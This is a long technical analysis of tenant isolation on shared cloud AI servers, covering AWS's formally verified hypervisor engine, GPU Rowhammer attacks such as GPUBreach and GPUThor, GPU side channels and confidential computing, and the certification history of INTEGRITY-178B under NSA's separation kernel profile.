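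AWS rents out its machines as "instances" of various types. The first two types with the engine were M9g and M9gd, both general-purpose and built around Graviton5. Techzine's *AWS Graviton5 available via M9g and M9gd instances* describes their processors, memory, storage and networking. Neither type has a GPU, and AWS's announcements of the engine do not name any GPU instance that uses it.

A customer could easily think otherwise, because the AWS product page presents the engine as part of the Nitro System, on which all of the company's newer instances rely, without saying which instances have the engine. AWSInsider's *Nitro System AWS AI Security* (2024) also quotes AWS as saying that its protection against access by its own operators covers the P4, P5, G5 and G6 GPU instances. That claim predates the engine and concerns AWS employees, so it is not evidence of a proof that tenants are safe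 from one another.

Those GPU instances have Intel or AMD processors, but the proofs rest on a model of Graviton5. To make the same claim for the GPU instances, AWS would need a new processor model and probably some new code. On the example server, it would also have to account for the NVSwitches and Fabric Manager.

The engine may still protect part of an AI workload. AWS also markets Graviton5 for AI agents, which use software tools as well as a model. A customer could run the tools on an M9g instance, where the engine would protect the agent's files and passwords from other tenants. The model would probably run on a GPU server without this protection.

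### What the proofs take for granted

Saidi names two assumptions, that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct, and refers readers to the whitepaper for details. The first is necessary because the proofs are about source code, while the processor runs the compiler's output. If the compiler translated a correct memory check into faulty machine code, the theorem would still be true of the source code, but the server would be insecure.

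The second assumption is that Graviton5 behaves as modeled in every respect. If the processor sometimes ignored a change to a translation table, A could still reach a page that the engine had taken away. For the same reason, the theorem does not cover physical attacks that make hardware misbehave.

AWS reduces some of this risk through testing. The team used Isabelle to turn certain specifications into runnable programs, then checked that the real system conforms to them. It also used property-based testing, which checks general rules on many generated inputs. These tests can reveal a mismatch between the model and the real system, but like other tests, they can't prove that there is none.

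Timing is harder to deal with. Suppose the hypervisor in the toy example saves effort by clearing only pages that contain something other than zero. Every page still holds 0 when A receives it, so the formula is satisfied. But if the model includes a clock that A can read, the property fails. Transferring an empty page takes 1 unit of time, and clearing a full one first takes 10, so A can tell whether B left the page empty. The hypervisor can close this leak by clearing every page, but a verifier whose model has no clock would have no reason to require that.

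In its accounts of the proofs, AWS defines confidentiality in terms of what an observer can see of the system's state and actions, and does not claim that the proofs cover timing or processor caches. Chong and colleagues call their definition of the observer "expansive", but that does not necessarily mean it includes a precise clock. AWS defends separately against processor side channels. *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes a design in which customers' instances never share the L1 or L2 caches, the ones closest to a core, or run threads on the same core at the same time.

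Researchers can include timing in a proof if they also model the hardware. Lau, Bourgeat and colleagues, in *Specification and Verification of Strong Timing Isolation of Hardware Enclaves*, argue that isolation on ordinary hardware is too weak to protect secrets from malicious code on the same machine. They verify timing isolation for enclaves, which are protected areas for running programs, that have special support from the processor. A cloud provider with standard processors could not get this result by improving its hypervisor alone.

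Devices can also break isolation, because they bypass the processor's translation tables. Suppose the toy machine has a device that belongs to A and can copy any page. A can then read B's number without owning the page, so clearing the page before a transfer does not help. The model needs an IOMMU, and the proof has to show that the hypervisor programs it correctly.

The open-source hypervisor NOVA includes this kind of protection. Help Net Security's *NOVA microhypervisor brings AMD DMA isolation to shared AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that its developer, BlueRock, added IOMMU support for AMD servers and turned it on by default. NOVA can restrict each device to specific pages of memory. BlueRock keeps formal specifications and proofs for NOVA in a separate branch of its code repository. A provider would need to check that these specifications and proofs cover the new AMD code and match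 the version it plans to use. NOVA is also still experimental.

A poor specification can make a proof useless even if the compiler and hardware are perfect. Suppose the verifier of the toy machine defines what A can observe to include who owns the page, but forgets to include the contents of a page A owns. States s and t would then count as the same to A even after an uncleared transfer. Isabelle would accept the proof because the theorem is true under that definition. An independent reviewer should therefore begin with the definition of what a tenant can observe.

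### seL4 and SeKVM

AWS did not have to invent the method. Mulligan names seL4 and SeKVM among the projects that inspired the engine.

seL4 is a microkernel, a very small operating system core, and engineers used Isabelle to verify it too. Its developers proved that the C code of its core operations matches an abstract specification. The proof was about a quarter of a million lines when they announced it and is now much longer. Amazon Science reports that they have observed no bugs in the verified parts, although they still rely on testing for unverified code and for assumptions that they cannot express formally. That is an impressive record, especially given how many flaws reviewers found in Intel's TDX module. But a microkernel does much less than a cloud hypervisor, so the record supports verifying small components more than it supports any claim about a whole server.

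SeKVM, an adaptation of KVM that researchers at Columbia University presented in May 2021, came closer to cloud computing. Like AWS, the researchers kept the security-critical functions in a small verified core and treated the rest of the hypervisor as untrusted. A provider can therefore keep a large, familiar hypervisor without verifying all of it.

Columbia Engineering called SeKVM the first formally verified system for cloud computing, and AWS calls its engine the first formally verified cloud hypervisor. Amazon Science more carefully says that AWS was the first to deploy such a hypervisor in a commercial cloud, which is easier to reconcile with Columbia's claim. Columbia Engineering also said that formal verification shows there are "no hidden security bugs to worry about", but this goes too far because a verified program can still have flaws that its specification or assumptions do not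 cover.

### Why a proof is not a certificate

Common Criteria requires a formal model of security policies at EAL6 and a formal design at EAL7, but neither level requires a machine-checked proof about the source code. Developers can use tests and less formal arguments to show that the code matches the design. In this respect, AWS has done more for the verified hypercalls than EAL7 requires.

In other respects, it has shown much less. An evaluation at these levels also covers user guidance, the development environment and delivery, and it includes penetration testing at AVA_VAN.5, in which evaluators could attack the unverified parts of the engine or look for processor behavior that the model gets wrong. A proof of the core hypercalls does not replace any of this work.

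The other main difference is independence, because AWS itself wrote the engine, chose the properties, modeled the processor and carried out the proofs. Isabelle rules out logical mistakes in the proofs, but AWS could still have chosen a weak property or an unrealistic assumption. In a Common Criteria evaluation, an outside laboratory would examine those choices. AWS's announcements do not mention such an evaluation of the engine.

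Wilson's slides list four documents under the heading "Independent Validation of Our Claims": the engine's whitepaper, an earlier whitepaper on the Nitro System, AWS's terms of service and NCC Group's 2023 review. AWS wrote all of these except the review. NCC Group finished its review before AWS announced the engine and excluded the Nitro hypervisor from its scope.

A laboratory could still use the proofs. AWS would write a security target claiming, for example, that one virtual machine on an M9g instance cannot read another's memory. AWS would also state the assumptions about the compiler and processor in that document. The evaluators would compare the theorem with the claim, check that AWS built the product from the verified source code, and spend most of their attack time on the parts the proofs don't cover.

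Proofs also have the advantage that AWS can rerun them whenever an engineer changes the code, whereas a certificate covers one version of a product. If a change breaks a verified property, the proof fails. Saidi promises that AWS will maintain the proofs as it adds features. Maintaining them would be especially valuable if AWS refused to release any version whose proofs fail. A customer could ask for that commitment in writing.

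### Whether outsiders can check the proofs

When AWS released the engine, Saidi wrote that the company planned to let third parties inspect the source code and formal proofs. He gave no date and did not say who would qualify. No outside reviewer appears to have published an assessment of the full proofs.

Outsiders have access to some of the work. In 2025, AWS published AutoCorrode, the library that contains μRust and the general tools for reasoning about it. In 2026, the team taught a tutorial at PLDI, a conference on programming languages, where participants worked on examples from the engine, spending an hour on reasoning about Rust code and another on proving confidentiality. The library and tutorial help other experts understand and criticize the method, but they would need the complete specifications and proofs to check AWS's claims about the product.

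Rerunning the proofs would be quick, since a slightly smaller version took half an hour on a laptop. Reading the specifications would take one person 165 working days, or about eight months, if they make up half of the 330,000 lines and a reviewer can study 1,000 lines a day.

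## Attack experiments on shared processors and GPUs

A hypervisor controls which memory each tenant can use, but isolation also depends on the hardware. Memory must hold its contents until someone writes to it, and one tenant must not be able to learn another's secrets by timing its own work. Researchers have built attacks that exploit failures of each condition, and these attacks can succeed against a hypervisor with no bugs. AWS's proofs assume correct hardware, and NIAP's virtualization profile leaves the hardware outside the evaluated product, so neither rules these attacks out.

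### Flipping bits in somebody else's row

DRAM, the usual kind of working memory, stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The cells sit in rows, and the chip opens a whole row at a time. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to refresh every row regularly, at least every 32 milliseconds in the GDDR6 memory on many graphics cards. If a program opens one row often enough between refreshes, nearby rows lose charge faster and some of their bits change. Researchers call this effect Rowhammer.

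The program reads only its own rows, and the hardware correctly allows each read. The damage occurs in a row that the program never accesses, so no access rule applies. Memory chips often have a defense that detects heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbors early. But it can track only a few rows at once, and attackers have learned to occupy it with decoy rows.

A flipped bit in an address translation table, or page table, can give a program access to somebody else's memory, whereas one in ordinary data may do little harm. Each page table entry contains a page number. If the bit worth 1,024 flips, the entry points 1,024 pages away from the correct page, or 4 megabytes away with 4-kilobyte pages. This could happen even if the hypervisor or driver wrote every entry correctly.

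### Three attacks on a workstation card

In *GPUHammer* (2025), University of Toronto researchers tested four memory banks on each of three NVIDIA GPUs. They found eight bit flips on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. They found none on a laptop RTX 3080, which also uses GDDR6, or on an A100, a data-center GPU with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They used the flips to make AI models less accurate but did not take over a machine.

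Three attacks published in 2026, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, start from an ordinary program run without administrator rights and written in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running code on its GPUs. All three work on the A6000 with error correction switched off. The table uses bit-flip counts that *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) collected from the original papers.

| Attack | Flips per memory bank | Flips per gigabyte | IOMMU | Result |
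|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeForge | 2.2 | 18 | Off | Full administrative control ("root") of the host |
| GPUBreach | 5.6 | 45 | On | Root on the host |
| GDDRHammer | 94.8 | 758 | Off | Read and write access to all the host's memory |

The number of bit flips did not determine how much the attacker could do. GPUBreach produced far fewer than GDDRHammer but, unlike GDDRHammer and GeForge, worked with the IOMMU on. Schneier (2026) reports in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that GeForge also worked on a consumer card, the RTX 3060, with 1,171 bit flips, and that machines often ship with the IOMMU off. Positive Technologies' *Rowhammer vs. Nvidia GPUs* (2026) also lists a disabled IOMMU as a condition for GeForge.

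In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) changed an entry in the attacker's own GPU page table, which gave the attacker's program access to all the memory on the card. They then attacked a second program that took turns with the first on the same GPU and ran example code from NVIDIA's library for quantum-resistant encryption. The key stayed in memory for less than a millisecond each time, but the attacker recovered it in 44 of 1,000 key exchanges. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who watches 50 exchanges has about a 90% chance of getting at least one key.

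In another experiment, the team changed a single instruction in a mathematical library on the GPU. The accuracy of five image-recognition models fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, while their speed changed by less than 7%. The attack did not alter the model files, so an integrity check on the weights would not have detected it.

In GPUBreach, the IOMMU correctly confined the GPU to the areas of main memory that NVIDIA's driver uses to exchange messages with the card. But the driver used some of the numbers in those messages without checking them, and false values made it write outside its own memory in the operating system's kernel. GPUBreach reports dozens of places where the driver uses values from the card unchecked. Better checks in the driver could block the out-of-bounds writes, the last step of the attack, even if the card's memory remains faulty.

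The attack would probably achieve less on the example server. Each tenant runs the GPU driver inside its own virtual machine, so the attack would only give B control of an operating system that B already controls. To reach A, B would still have to get through the hypervisor or the switches. If the provider instead ran A and B in containers that shared a kernel containing the driver, root access would expose both tenants.

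GPUBreach does not work under every form of time-slicing. It needs Unified Virtual Memory, which lets the processor and GPU share one set of addresses and is unavailable when several virtual GPUs take turns on one card. The GPUBreach paper lists the effects of MIG partitions and GPU confidential computing on the attack as unknown.

### Why error correction worked until 2026

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), as TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* reported. ECC stores extra check bits with the data. On the workstation cards, it appears to protect memory in 16-byte words. It can correct one flipped bit in a word and detect two.

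Three bit flips in a word are worse than two because the hardware may change the data to the wrong value and report nothing unusual. In the error-correcting code, valid words differ from each other in at least four bits. After one flip, the original is the closest valid word, so the hardware restores it. After two, another valid word may be just as close, so the hardware reports an error. After three, a different valid word may be only one bit away, and the hardware then changes the data to that word.

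ECC takes up about 6% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%, which gave users reason to leave it off. GPUBreach reports that two cloud providers disabled it by default on cards of this type. But ECC stopped all the attacks described so far, because two flips rarely landed in the same word.

A short calculation shows how rarely. Suppose F flips fall at random among W words. The expected numbers of words with two and three flips are about

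F² / (2W) and F³ / (6W²)

A gigabyte contains about 67 million 16-byte words. With GDDRHammer's 758 flips per gigabyte, the first formula gives about 0.004 double flips per gigabyte, or 0.2 on the whole card. GPUThor, a more intensive attack from the Toronto group, produced 114,488 flips per gigabyte on an A6000, 151 times as many. At that rate, the formula gives about 98 double flips per gigabyte, nearly 23,000 times as many.

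The assumption that flips are random fits the measurements fairly well. On an A5000, the most vulnerable card, the team tested about a quarter of a gigabyte of memory and found 94,388 flips. They found 306 double flips, where the formulas predict about 265, and 2 triple flips, where the formulas predict about 0.5. Error correction had looked like a strong barrier largely because earlier attacks were weak.

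The GPUThor team then attacked an A6000 with ECC on, causing about one uncorrectable error an hour. Each error made the card unusable until a reset, so these errors alone would let one tenant repeatedly stop another's work on a shared GPU. The team also gained root on the host. Finding suitable memory locations took about four days, and the final attack gained control of the GPU's memory in less than two minutes.

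The IOMMU still made the attack harder. With a silent triple flip, the attacker could reach root even with the IOMMU on, but the team found only one such flip that it could use. Double flips were easier to find, with 26 of 94 suitable. The GPU shuts down the attacker's program within about 10 milliseconds of detecting a double flip, but the team showed that this was enough time to take over the host when the IOMMU was off.

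The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) says that the takeover worked with ECC enabled on all four cards the team studied. The team's paper demonstrates this only on the A6000. The other three cards were in a cloud whose provider did not let the researchers enable ECC.

NVIDIA published a new notice on August 21, 2026. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing resources among researchers, passed on its advice to use ECC and IOMMU isolation together, choose data-center products where more assurance is needed, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review how users share GPUs. A driver update alone does not fix the problem. The flaw has no CVE number, the usual identifier in public vulnerability lists, so an evaluator who searches only by CVE would miss it.

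The researchers plan to publish their code, and The Next Web expects the release on November 15, 2026. A proficient person might then need four days with the target card and standard equipment. Under the Common Criteria points table, the attack could score 8 points, with 1 for time, 3 for expertise and 4 for access. That score would put it within reach of a basic attacker, and a product that claimed to resist it on this card would fail every AVA_VAN grade. The score would be higher if the published code needed much work to run on another machine.

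### From workstation cards to data-center GPUs

According to The Next Web, NVIDIA says GPUThor's access patterns caused no bit flips on cards with HBM2e or GDDR6X memory. The Toronto group found none on an A30, a data-center GPU with HBM2, but it also found none on the A10, L4 and L40, which are server cards with GDDR6. Memory type therefore does not fully explain why some cards showed flips and others did not, and the chips' built-in defenses may matter as much.

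The example server's H100 GPUs use HBM, and neither GPUHammer nor GPUThor includes a test on an H100. The risk to such GPUs is inferred. An attacker would have to flip several bits in one word of HBM, and the GPU's error correction would then have to miscorrect them. GPUThor argues that the miscorrection would happen on the A100 and later server GPUs because they still use the same class of error-correcting code, but it does not demonstrate the necessary bit flips on any of them.

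Server GPUs from the A100 onward can confine many memory errors to the application that triggered them, so B would find it harder to crash A's work on a shared card. GPUs with HBM3 also have extra error correction inside the memory chips, which hides single bit flips from an attacker looking for weak spots. However, researchers have overcome similar protection in DDR5, a type of main memory.

NVIDIA has not said that its data-center GPUs are immune to Rowhammer. The GPUBreach team thinks the company's earlier notice suggests that Rowhammer may affect several GPU generations, including Hopper, the H100's generation. A provider can reasonably treat the risk as lower on an H100 than on an A6000 and still keep tenants A and B on separate GPUs.

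### Reading a secret from the clock

Side-channel attacks can reveal a victim's secrets without changing its data. Suppose tenants A and B share a cache, a small store of recently used data. If A's program uses a secret to choose which entry to look up, the lookup may push some of B's data out of the cache. B's next read of that data then takes longer, which tells B something about the entry A used. Links between chips can leak information in a similar way, because heavy traffic from one tenant may delay another's.

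Such leaks could occur between MIG partitions, because a GPU has many small structures besides the ones that NVIDIA divides among the partitions. In 2023, Zhang, Allen and colleagues worked out how NVIDIA's GPUs cache address translations and used the results to challenge MIG's isolation. If two partitions share one of these caches, B may be able to see the effects of A's activity even though neither can read the other's memory.

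Assigning whole GPUs to tenants removes many of these shared structures but not the interconnect. *Spy in the GPU-box* (2023) and *NVBleed* (2025) demonstrated side channels between GPUs in the same machine. On the example server, the switches block direct traffic between A's and B's GPUs. An evaluator would also want to measure whether A's traffic changes the speed of B's traffic, which cannot be determined from a routing table.

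Main processors have the same kind of problem. Rauscher, Weissteiner and Gruss showed in *TELESCOPE* (2026) that performance counters, which record events such as cache misses, can leak data from virtual machines protected by Intel's TDX when read on a neighboring core. A malicious host is better placed to use this attack than tenant B, because a hypervisor can normally stop tenants from reading another core's counters.

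The leakage rate determines what an attacker can steal. Suppose B makes r measurements a second and guesses one bit from each, with probability e of being wrong. Information theory limits the rate to

r × (1 − H(e)), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e)

If B takes 1,000 measurements a second and guesses correctly 60% of the time, it can obtain at most about 29 bits a second. At that rate, B would need about 9 seconds to obtain a 256-bit encryption key and about 1,200 years to obtain 140 gigabytes of model weights. But if the key decrypts a stored copy of the weights, B needs only the key and the encrypted file to obtain them.

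Adding random delays slows the leak without stopping it. If B's accuracy falls from 60% to 51%, the limit drops to about 0.3 bits a second, and leaking the key takes 15 minutes. A tenfold cut in B's advantage over chance reduces the limit about a hundredfold.

Many published leakage rates come from covert channels, where the researchers control both the sender and the receiver, and the sender transmits as clearly as possible. A real victim does not cooperate, so its secrets will usually leak more slowly on the same hardware. A covert-channel result still proves that the two sides are not fully isolated.

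### Encrypting the path to the GPU

GPU confidential computing extends protections like Intel TDX's from the main processor to the GPU. NVIDIA introduced it with the H100 generation. The tenant's protected virtual machine and the GPU set up shared secret keys, then encrypt the data they exchange over PCIe, the server's internal connection. The virtual machine and the GPU also supply attestation reports, which the tenant can check before sending anything sensitive.

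The encryption protects data in transit, but the GPU has to compute on decrypted data, which it keeps in a protected region of its memory that the host cannot access. For tenant A, this is mainly a second line of defense. If tenant B escapes from its virtual machine and takes over the hypervisor, A's data should remain unreadable. B could still shut down A's machine, because confidential computing does not guarantee availability.

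In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (MLSys 2026), Gu, Valdez and colleagues examined how well this works. Their test server had AMD processors and eight H100 GPUs, much like the example server. Confidential computing on that server did not support several GPUs at once, so they gave a single GPU to a protected virtual machine and therefore did not test NVLink or the switches.

NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel drivers but not of the GPU's firmware or most of CUDA. The researchers added monitoring code to the open drivers, intercepted calls to the closed libraries, and read the shared memory that all the encrypted data pass through. They also compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents.

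In one test, researchers acted as a malicious host and made about 4.2 million reads across the GPU's entire control register area. The share of reads that returned non-zero values fell from 7.94% without confidential computing to 0.02% (1,042 locations) with it on. The firewall hides most of the registers, but NVIDIA does not document what the remaining ones do, so the researchers could not tell whether any of them are dangerous.

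They then followed six paths by which data or commands travel between the virtual machine and the GPU.

| Path | What Gu and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | Contents encrypted, but most of the information about each message readable; a host could change the order of commands, repeat them or drop them |
| Memory transfers through the control processor | Contents encrypted; the time taken reveals something about the size of large transfers |
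| Reports of memory faults | Reports encrypted; a host can see when a new one arrives, which is a low risk |
| Memory shared between processor and GPU | Some command queues unprotected, although signatures may still stop altered commands |
| Clearing of GPU memory | Commands signed but readable; the signal that clearing has finished unprotected |
| CUDA data and programs | Unknown, because the relevant code is closed |

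The two timing and fault findings are of little use to an attacker. The command queue is more serious because a host might use it to interfere with the GPU's operation without breaking any encryption. The unprotected completion signal also matters for memory reuse. If a host could make the signal report completion before the memory was cleared, the driver might release memory that still held A's data. Gu and colleagues found that a host could tamper with the signal but did not show that this leads to such a leak.

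None of these findings gave the researchers a tenant's data or model weights. However, they could not check the path that carries the most valuable material, including training data, weights and the programs that process them. From outside, they could see that CUDA obtains encryption keys but not how it uses them, so they made an informed guess about how NVIDIA protects this traffic. NVIDIA could settle the question by letting an independent laboratory read the code.

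Closed documentation also caused smaller gaps. An NVIDIA talk and NVIDIA's patents give different accounts of which processor on the GPU performs attestation, and the researchers could not determine which is correct for the H100. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA before publication.

### How much one result can settle

A single successful attack disproves a claim that isolation always holds on the tested hardware and settings. GPUThor's takeover of one A6000 disproves the general claim that ECC prevents Rowhammer attacks on this card model. It does not show how many A6000 cards are equally vulnerable, since bit flips vary from chip to chip, and it is only indirect evidence about an H100.

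A failed attack is less conclusive than a successful one. GPUThor tested one gigabyte of memory on the A30 and found no bit flips. If flips occur at random, the 3/n rule for trials with no events gives a 95% upper bound of 3 flips per gigabyte. The A30 has 24 gigabytes, so the card could still contain up to 72 vulnerable bits, and a page-table attack may need only one in the right place.

That bound applies only to the access patterns the team tried. On the A6000, GPUHammer found an average of 2 flips per bank in 2025, and GPUThor found 14,311 a year later, after the researchers had learned how the card's defenses worked. A provider that relies on a clean test of its H100 GPUs would need to know which patterns the testers used, and to repeat the test when someone publishes better ones.

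## What happened to hypervisors after certification

A certificate records a laboratory's conclusions about one version of a product. Afterward, the developer releases new versions, outsiders keep looking for flaws, and the authority behind the requirements may revise or withdraw them. INTEGRITY-178B, an operating system that Green Hills Software makes for aircraft and military equipment, is an unusually well-documented example. It passed an evaluation against the US government's requirements for separation kernels in 2008 and again in 2011. The government withdrew those requirements later in 2011.

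### A profile that took four years to write

The US National Security Agency (NSA) began planning the *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness* (SKPP) in 2003. It gave the work to four analysts from the MITRE Corporation and the Naval Postgraduate School, who started from an unpublished industry draft. NSA published the profile, about 180 pages long, in 2007. Levin, Nguyen and colleagues, who wrote it, later explained their choices in *Separation Kernel Protection Profile Revisited*.

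A kernel that meets the profile divides programs and resources among partitions. When it starts, it reads a configuration file that lists the permitted flows of information. The file can contain one set of rules for flows between whole partitions and another for what an individual program may do with an individual resource.

The authors and NSA spent months working out what should happen when the two sets of rules conflict. In the original version, both had to permit a flow. In September 2006, NSA told the authors to give the detailed rules priority. The authors objected that this priority was arbitrary and that a profile should not dictate how vendors build their products. They submitted the final version in October.

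| Rule between partitions | Rule for the program | Original version | September 2006 | Final version, both sets active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Allow | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Allow | None | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Allow | Deny | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Deny | Allow | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |

The last row matters most to tenants. Suppose tenants A and B have separate partitions with no permitted flow between them, and an administrator mistakenly adds a rule that lets one of B's programs read A's memory. Under the September version, B gets the data. The original and final versions block it because the rule between partitions still applies. However, the final version also lets the operator run the kernel with only the detailed rules active, in which case the mistake exposes A's data. Levin and colleagues suggest that vendors make the stricter original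 version the default.

The profile also covers programs that sit between partitions. Security staff must identify a basic set of flows that contains no loops, and any program that can cause a flow outside this set must be trusted. On the example server, the management service exchanges messages with both tenants, so information could travel from A through the service to B and back. Removing the loops means treating the service as trusted. The rule would then require somebody to examine the service, though this would not make the service safe.

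### What the profile demanded

The NSA wanted "high robustness", a US defense term that covers both the strength of a protection and confidence that it works. The authors started with the EAL6 package and added requirements from EAL7, such as testing against the source code. They also wrote new requirements for matters the Common Criteria did not then cover, including secure start-up and hardware.

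Unlike NIAP's current virtualization profile, the SKPP covered the hardware platform. The developer had to define and specify the platform, and the evaluation included tests of its conformance and security and a search for vulnerabilities. According to Levin and colleagues, even a product that met EAL7 would not count as highly robust if its evaluation left out the hardware.

NSA itself had to run penetration tests to show that a product could resist an attacker with high attack potential. The developer also needed a plan for maintaining the rating after the evaluation. NIAP's *Validation Report Separation Kernel Protection Profile 1.03* (2007) called the profile a very good set of requirements for particular kinds of high-assurance application. It said the profile was not intended for general-purpose operating systems, although such a system could run on top of a separation kernel.

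The profile lists covert channels as a threat and requires developers to analyze them. If some remain, it assumes that every program on the machine is trustworthy enough to outweigh the risk that it will use them. An aircraft manufacturer can try to meet this condition because it chooses all the software in its avionics, but a public cloud provider cannot, because tenant B may be anyone who can pay.

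### Two certificates and one circuit board

The laboratory SAIC was already evaluating INTEGRITY-178B in August 2005 (Green Hills Software, 2005) and finished in April 2008, more than two and a half years later. The evaluation began before the profile was final. NIAP's *Validation Report Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2008) explains that the evaluators had to develop much of their own method because nobody had written instructions for evaluating many of the profile's new requirements. NIAP's validators reviewed the security target, the design and the tests in detail at three points.

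The certified product was small. It had no file system, command prompt or user logins, and the evaluated version contained no device drivers. Green Hills' tests were fully automated and recorded which parts of the code and which decision points they reached. They came much closer to complete coverage than the tests of Nutanix's and Red Hat's products could have, but those products have far more code.

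The certification records list three versions of Green Hills Software's INTEGRITY-178B separation kernel. The first certificate and its maintenance update appear in sec-certs' *Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel*, an entry in a research project's certificate database. The third version appears in NIAP's *Common Criteria Certificate* (2011).

| Date | Event | Software version | Hardware |
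|---|---|---|---|
| September 1, 2008 | First certificate | IN-ICR750-0101-GH01_Rel | A CompactPCI card with a PowerPC 750CXe processor |
| July 31, 2009 | Maintenance update | IN-ISP448-0100-SK_LMFWPCD2_Rel | A processor card for the F-35 fighter, with a PowerPC 7448 |
| January 31, 2011 | Second certificate | IN-ICR750-0402-GH01_Rel | The same card and processor as in 2008 |

The maintenance update moved the product to a different processor within eleven months of the first certificate, so the profile's maintenance process worked at least once. The second certificate required another evaluation. Green Hills Software (2011) announced that the new version supported more programming interfaces, along with networking and a file system for applications.

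NIAP's description of the hardware changed between the two certificates. The CompactPCI card plugs into a PCI bus, which it can share with other devices. According to the 2008 report, the card drew power from the bus, but its security did not depend on the bus or on anything connected to it. NIAP's *Validation Report Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2011) instead warns that, because of how PCI hardware works, it may be necessary to trust some of the other devices on the bus. It also warns that giving a partition direct access to some devices may require trusting that partition.

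The card and processor were the same, so the evaluators or the developer had probably learned more about the bus. A buyer in 2008 who relied on the first description might have connected an untrusted device and believed the certificate covered that setup. The example server's GPUs raise a similar problem. Even one of the most thorough evaluations of its time could miss a point like this, so a buyer should look closely at what any certificate assumes about devices.

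### Whether it was really EAL6+

Green Hills advertised the result as EAL6+, and the 2011 certificate lists the assurance level as "EAL 6+, High Robustness". However, both of NIAP's validation reports state that the product does not technically satisfy any EAL. The profile had replaced so many standard requirements with its own that its requirements no longer matched a Common Criteria package.

The team that wrote the profile contacted NIAP about the contradiction. Early drafts of the profile had discussed an EAL6+ claim, but the team dropped it because NSA had not approved any analysis showing that the new requirements amounted to EAL6 with additions. In December 2008, NIAP replied that the product's security target covered the intent of all the EAL6 requirements and some of those from EAL7. Levin and colleagues were not satisfied, because the security target made no EAL claim and no one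 had published criteria for translating the new requirements into a level.

The evaluation itself may still have been as strong as one at EAL6, or stronger in its treatment of hardware. But nobody had demonstrated the formal equivalence that the label implied. Control Global's *Green Hills Software's Integrity OS gets NIAP security certification* (2008) reported the company's claim that only an operating system with this rating is certified to protect classified information from hostile and well-funded attackers. NIAP's report, by contrast, disclaims any endorsement or warranty by the US government.

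### Why NSA withdrew the profile

NIAP reported in its withdrawal notice that NSA, while working on evaluations under the profile, had found difficulties with "assurance maintenance, scalability, cost and complexity when applied to complex commodity platforms". The director of NSA's information assurance branch approved the decision based on research by its vulnerability analysts. One of the three documents cited in support was called "Separation Kernels on Commodity Workstations", which suggests that ordinary computers were the main difficulty, more than small boards in aircraft.

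The certified version of INTEGRITY-178B ran on one processor on one card. A workstation contains many more chips, most with their own firmware, and manufacturers replace its parts every year or so. The SKPP required evaluations to cover the hardware, so each new model would have needed more work. An AI server with two large processors, eight GPUs and several switches would be even harder to evaluate.

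NSA also concluded that meeting the profile did not alone give enough confidence that a larger system built around the product would protect national security information. Aviation Today reports that the agency stopped supporting the certification of operating systems, including separation kernels, and focused instead on the evidence for whole systems. NSA still considered separation kernels a sound design choice for security-critical systems, and advised companies that build them to keep using the SKPP as a reference.

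NSA withdrew the profile because the method was hard to apply to modern hardware and to keep up to date, and because a kernel is only part of a system. None of these reasons is a finding that INTEGRITY-178B was insecure.

### Green Hills and SYSGO

About nine years later, Aviation Today asked two competitors what the certificates were still worth. Markus Jastroch, speaking for SYSGO, the German company that makes the separation kernel PikeOS, argued that security at high assurance levels depends heavily on the environment a product runs in, which an evaluator cannot know in advance. He added that, as far as SYSGO knew, nobody had maintained any SKPP certificate since the withdrawal, so any flaws discovered since then remained in the certified versions.

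Richard Jaenicke of Green Hills called the last point "technically correct" but irrelevant. CVE, the public list of known vulnerabilities, had no entries for INTEGRITY-178 or its successor. Green Hills also based new versions on the certified code, and gave customers with high security needs up-to-date evidence prepared to the same standard as the original.

Both companies had a commercial interest in their claims. SYSGO was renewing its own certificates with Germany's certification body, so it had good reason to emphasize renewal. Green Hills had the only operating system certified under the SKPP, which gave it a reason to argue that the profile was still relevant.

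The absence of CVE entries is the weaker of Green Hills' two arguments. A flaw appears on the list only after someone finds it, reports it and requests a number. Few outside researchers can get a fighter jet's processor card and its software, whereas anyone can download KVM. A CVE search would also miss some known weaknesses, such as the one GPUThor exploits to attack graphics memory.

The argument about evidence is stronger. Green Hills Software's *Security-Critical Overview* lists the documents the company prepares for customers, including a formal model and proof, a covert channel analysis, a vulnerability analysis for the customer's hardware and an assessment of how changes affect security. A customer with enough expertise could learn more from them than from an old certificate. But the customer, or someone it trusts, would have to check them, because the original laboratory has not evaluated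 the new version.

In its marketing, the company lists EAL6+ among the certifications of a newer product, INTEGRITY-178 tuMP, but the certificates apply only to named versions of INTEGRITY-178B on named hardware. The newer product has since been used in a military training system that met NSA's "Raise the Bar" standards for passing data between networks with different classifications. That assessment covered the complete system, which is the approach NSA said in 2011 that it preferred.

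### A second attempt in Europe

In 2018, an EU-funded project called certMILS drafted a new profile for separation kernels, made modular so that simple products would not have to meet requirements written for complex ones. *MILS Community Feedback on the Separation Kernel Protection Profile Draft* reports the opinions of 12 people, at least four of them kernel developers. They generally supported a new profile, which is not surprising, since SYSGO took part in the project and the respondents mostly had an interest in the subject.

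Their disagreements and technical comments are more useful. When asked which assurance level they needed, eight people gave answers ranging from EAL3 to EAL7. One suggested concentrating on the AVA_VAN grade instead, to avoid unnecessary paperwork.

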